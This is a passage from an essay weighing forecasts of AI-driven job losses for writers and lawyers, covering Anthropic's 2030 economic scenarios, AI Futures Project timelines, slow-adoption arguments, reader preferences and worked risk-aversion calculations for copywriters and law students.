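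The five years in the May 2025 warning end in May 2030. US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, so reaching even the lower figure in the forecast would require a rise of about six points. That could happen quickly, since unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years after the end of 2007. Low unemployment in 2026 neither refutes nor supports the forecast. The forecast can't be tested, though, if the five years restart whenever someone repeats it. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) still described it in November 2026 as a warning about the next five years.

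Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is less worried. He wrote in July 2026 that AI had so far had no significant effect on the American labour market, and that he didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. There is no occupation in O*NET for which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct it and catch its errors. McCrory's forecast runs to mid-2027 and Amodei's to 2030, so both could be right.

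McCrory's evidence may miss the people most at risk. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers in jobs whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. But official statistics sort unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who can't find a first job as a paralegal doesn't count as an unemployed paralegal.

In September 2026, Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the American economy in 2030. The table combines the output figures from Brown (2026), *How AI might reshape the economy*, with details from a Chinese news report, 葛 (2026), *程序员转行电工*. "Knowledge workers" here means people who work mainly with information, including writers and lawyers.

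| Scenario | US output in 2030 | Compared with no AI | Knowledge workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% | Unemployment stays in its usual range |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% | Pay almost stops growing |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% | Share of the workforce falls from 62.2% to 48.7% |

In the extreme scenario, 13.5% of the workforce leaves knowledge work. Of the whole workforce, 5.2% find jobs such as nursing or electrical work, and the other 8.3%, about one in eight of today's knowledge workers, are still without a job in 2030. When Anthropic asked more than 10,000 Americans what they expected, the typical answer was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment at about 5%. About a tenth expected something like the extreme one. The scenarios leave out recessions and government responses, and they have no probabilities attached.

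In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They also think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

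Lifland and colleagues' main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. This could mean that progress is outpacing cautious forecasts, or that the model is unreliable. They acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made errors.

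The group's forecasting record is respectable but not precise. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the group's earlier scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure the group later raised to about 75%. The group's forecast dates also change a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved more than a year earlier in a single quarter.

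The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not how employers will use it. Even if a model could do every task in a newsroom in 2027, publishers would still have to buy it, trust it and find readers for its work. But a model that good could also help publishers reorganise, so adoption might be much faster than with earlier technology.

### Why the effects may come slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that slower human and organisational change will hold back its effects more than any limit on what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. It argues that where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI trails its invention by decades. Electricity also started slowly,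 since factories gained little from electric motors until owners had redesigned buildings laid out around a steam engine.

There is some evidence of the same delay with AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that open-source software projects had reorganised their work around AI, while traditional companies often changed very little even when individual employees became more productive. Such a delay would protect staff writers much more than freelancers, whose clients usually have nothing to reorganise.

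Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks. They found that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Forecasts based on programming, where tests can check the code, may therefore overestimate how well AI will do at reporting or legal work.

The quality of advertising copy is fairly easy to measure. An online shop can show half its visitors one product description and half another, then keep the one that sells more. A company could therefore let a model write hundreds of versions and choose among them without an editor. No such test exists for an investigation into a city council, because its value may depend on a fact that nobody else has found. Copywriters should therefore be less reassured by the argument than reporters.

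Lawyers might also take less comfort from it, because governments can remove some of the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who defend existing professions for their own sake, and cite bans on AI legal advice as an example of resistance that holds back useful technology. If states relaxed those rules, lawyers would lose part of the protection that has slowed AI's effect on their work.

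### More writing, or human writing

Cheaper writing could create more work for writers by increasing demand, which is known as the rebound effect or Jevons paradox. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, applies the idea to law, where lower prices might bring in new clients. Amodei made the same argument in May 2026 but added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so the new demand may arrive too late for the people who lose their jobs.

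Large law firms' hours have held up so far, but clients posted fewer content-writing jobs on Upwork as AI made such writing cheaper. Many of those clients probably get more text than before, but from a chatbot. Readers' time is also limited, and a travel site that publishes ten times as many guides for the same money won't get people to take ten times as many holidays. Even where demand grows, the gains may not go to the people whose work is automated. Lichtenberg suggests that partners could prosper while first-year lawyers lose the document review they used to do.

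Some writers may keep their work because readers want a person to have written it. Amodei points out that people still admire chess players, although machines play better. But that admiration supports only a small number of professionals, and few people admire the author of a press release. The preference for human writers seems most likely to help novelists, columnists and others whose readers follow them by name.

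Readers' stated preference for human work is a poor guide to what they would pay. Only 12% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Yet in an experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, where readers didn't know who had written each passage, even trained readers preferred the work of a model trained on an author's books. Readers' aversion to AI writing may therefore depend on knowing that a machine was involved, which American newspapers rarely disclose.

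To test this properly, a researcher could offer the same article to two randomly chosen groups, tell one that a model wrote it, and compare how much each group pays. A publisher needs to know what share of readers would cancel. Suppose a magazine has 10,000 subscribers who each pay $120 a year, and four writers who together cost $240,000 a year. If it replaced the writers with a model that cost almost nothing, it would be worse off only if more than 2,000 subscribers, or 20%, cancelled. Far more than 20% might say they dislike AI articles but keep their subscriptions.

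Legal responsibility is a firmer protection, but only one person has to sign. In the GDPval figures, reviewing work took about a quarter as long as producing it. If a firm's workload did not grow, one lawyer checking and signing drafts could handle what three or four used to write.

### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides agree on much of the record but disagree about how far its patterns will continue. The table lists the four questions that divide them most, the evidence so far on each, and the observations that would favour each side.

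| Question | Evidence so far | Would point to larger losses | Would point to smaller losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will buyers want much more text as it gets cheaper? | Content-writing posts fell; law firms' hours held up | Prices fall and writers' total paid hours fall too | People who never hired a writer or lawyer start to do so |
| Can AI take the remaining tasks without the person? | Freelance pieces went first; Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut staff | Newspapers cover the same councils and courts with far fewer reporters | Firms automate drafting and go on hiring for the whole job |
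| Can a machine judge quality? | Two experts comparing the same work agreed 71% of the time | Publishers print text that no person has read, and complaints don't rise | Invented quotations and cases keep getting through automated checks |
| How fast will firms adopt AI? | Danish journalists who used chatbots saved about an hour a week in 2024; use has risen since | Time savings grow and job ads fall first at firms that use AI most | Firms have much better tools in 2028 but similar staff numbers |

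The third question may matter most for writers who now earn their living by checking drafts. If software could reliably tell a sound article from one that only seems sound, clients would no longer need a person to correct drafts, and editors and junior lawyers would lose much of the protection that review work gives them. Experts often disagree about quality, so it will be hard to prove that software judges it as well as they do, but clients buying cheap copy may not ask for proof.

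Adoption is the easiest of the four to observe and should provide the earliest answer. If the Danish researchers repeated their comparison with 2026 records and found that workplaces that encourage chatbots had started to hire fewer young people than other workplaces, it would be much harder to blame the pandemic or remote work.

### Why a small chance can justify worry

A writer can reasonably worry about losing her job even if she thinks she will probably keep it. Suppose a copywriter earns $60,000 a year and there is a 10% chance that AI will cut her income to $20,000. Her expected loss is $4,000 a year, but she would actually lose either nothing or two-thirds of her income.

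Economists often assume that halving someone's income hurts her equally whatever she earned to start with, and they represent this with a logarithm. The certain income *C* that she would find as good as the gamble is then given by

ln *C* = 0.9 × ln 60,000 + 0.1 × ln 20,000

so *C* is about $53,800. She would give up $6,200 a year to be rid of the risk, over half as much again as her average loss. A more cautious person would give up more. If the copywriter's aversion to risk is three times as strong, a value some economists use, she would accept about $44,700 and give up $15,300.

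Writers can't buy much insurance against losing income to AI. An insurer can cover house fires because they seldom happen to all its customers at once, whereas a better model could hurt every copywriter in the same year. Unemployment benefits are temporary, and American freelancers usually don't qualify for them.

Amodei proposes wage insurance, in which the government pays people who have to take a worse job the difference between their old and new salaries. In the example, it would pay the copywriter $40,000 a year and, if it lasted, remove most of her reason to worry. But Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said at the same May 2026 event that earlier American aid for workers who lost jobs to trade with Mexico and Canada had failed because the benefits were too hard to get.

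The risk also accumulates over time. A 2% chance each year of losing a career to AI would hardly show up in a survey about the next two years, but over twenty years it compounds to 33%. A 25-year-old reporter therefore has more reason to think about this long-term risk than a 60-year-old one.

These reasons for worry don't justify overestimating the risk. A copywriter who thinks she has a 50% chance of losing her job to AI, without good evidence, will make worse decisions. Even if she puts the chance at 10%, she may worry a good deal, and she can save more, look for clients who value her knowledge of their business, and learn to use the tools. Those steps would help her even if AI never took her job.

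### What too much worry costs

Someone who overestimates the risk pays too much to avoid it. Suppose the copywriter's real chance of falling to $20,000 is 5%, but she believes it is 20%. By the same formula, removing the risk is worth about $3,200 a year to her, but she is willing to give up about $11,800. She might take a duller, safer job that pays $10,000 less and be worse off.

Fear can also cause some of the harm people fear. If many households save more because they expect to lose their jobs, shops and restaurants sell less and hire fewer people. Advertisers then cut their budgets, and copywriters lose work even though no model has replaced them. Kollmeyer mentions a widely shared report by Citrini Research that described AI job losses dragging down the whole economy and shook markets when it appeared. It is hard to say how much households have cut their spending because of AI, since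 inflation and war also give them reasons to be careful.

Careers are harder to reverse than spending. Suppose law school costs a graduate $300,000 in fees and lost pay and raises her earnings by $40,000 a year. She breaks even after seven and a half years of the higher pay. Over a thirty-year career, ignoring interest, law school is worth the money on average unless the chance of losing that whole advantage is above about 11.5% in every year after she graduates, or about 70% within ten years. A student who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast and expects law firms to move fast might believe the risk is that high, while one who finds McCrory more convincing would not. A student who is cautious or has to borrow at high interest should accept less risk than that.

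Freelancers who expect to lose their work anyway may also accept too little for it. A client who says a chatbot could write the article for free may be bluffing, or may have tried one and disliked the result. A writer who is sure her trade is finished may take $40 for an article the client would still have bought for $60.
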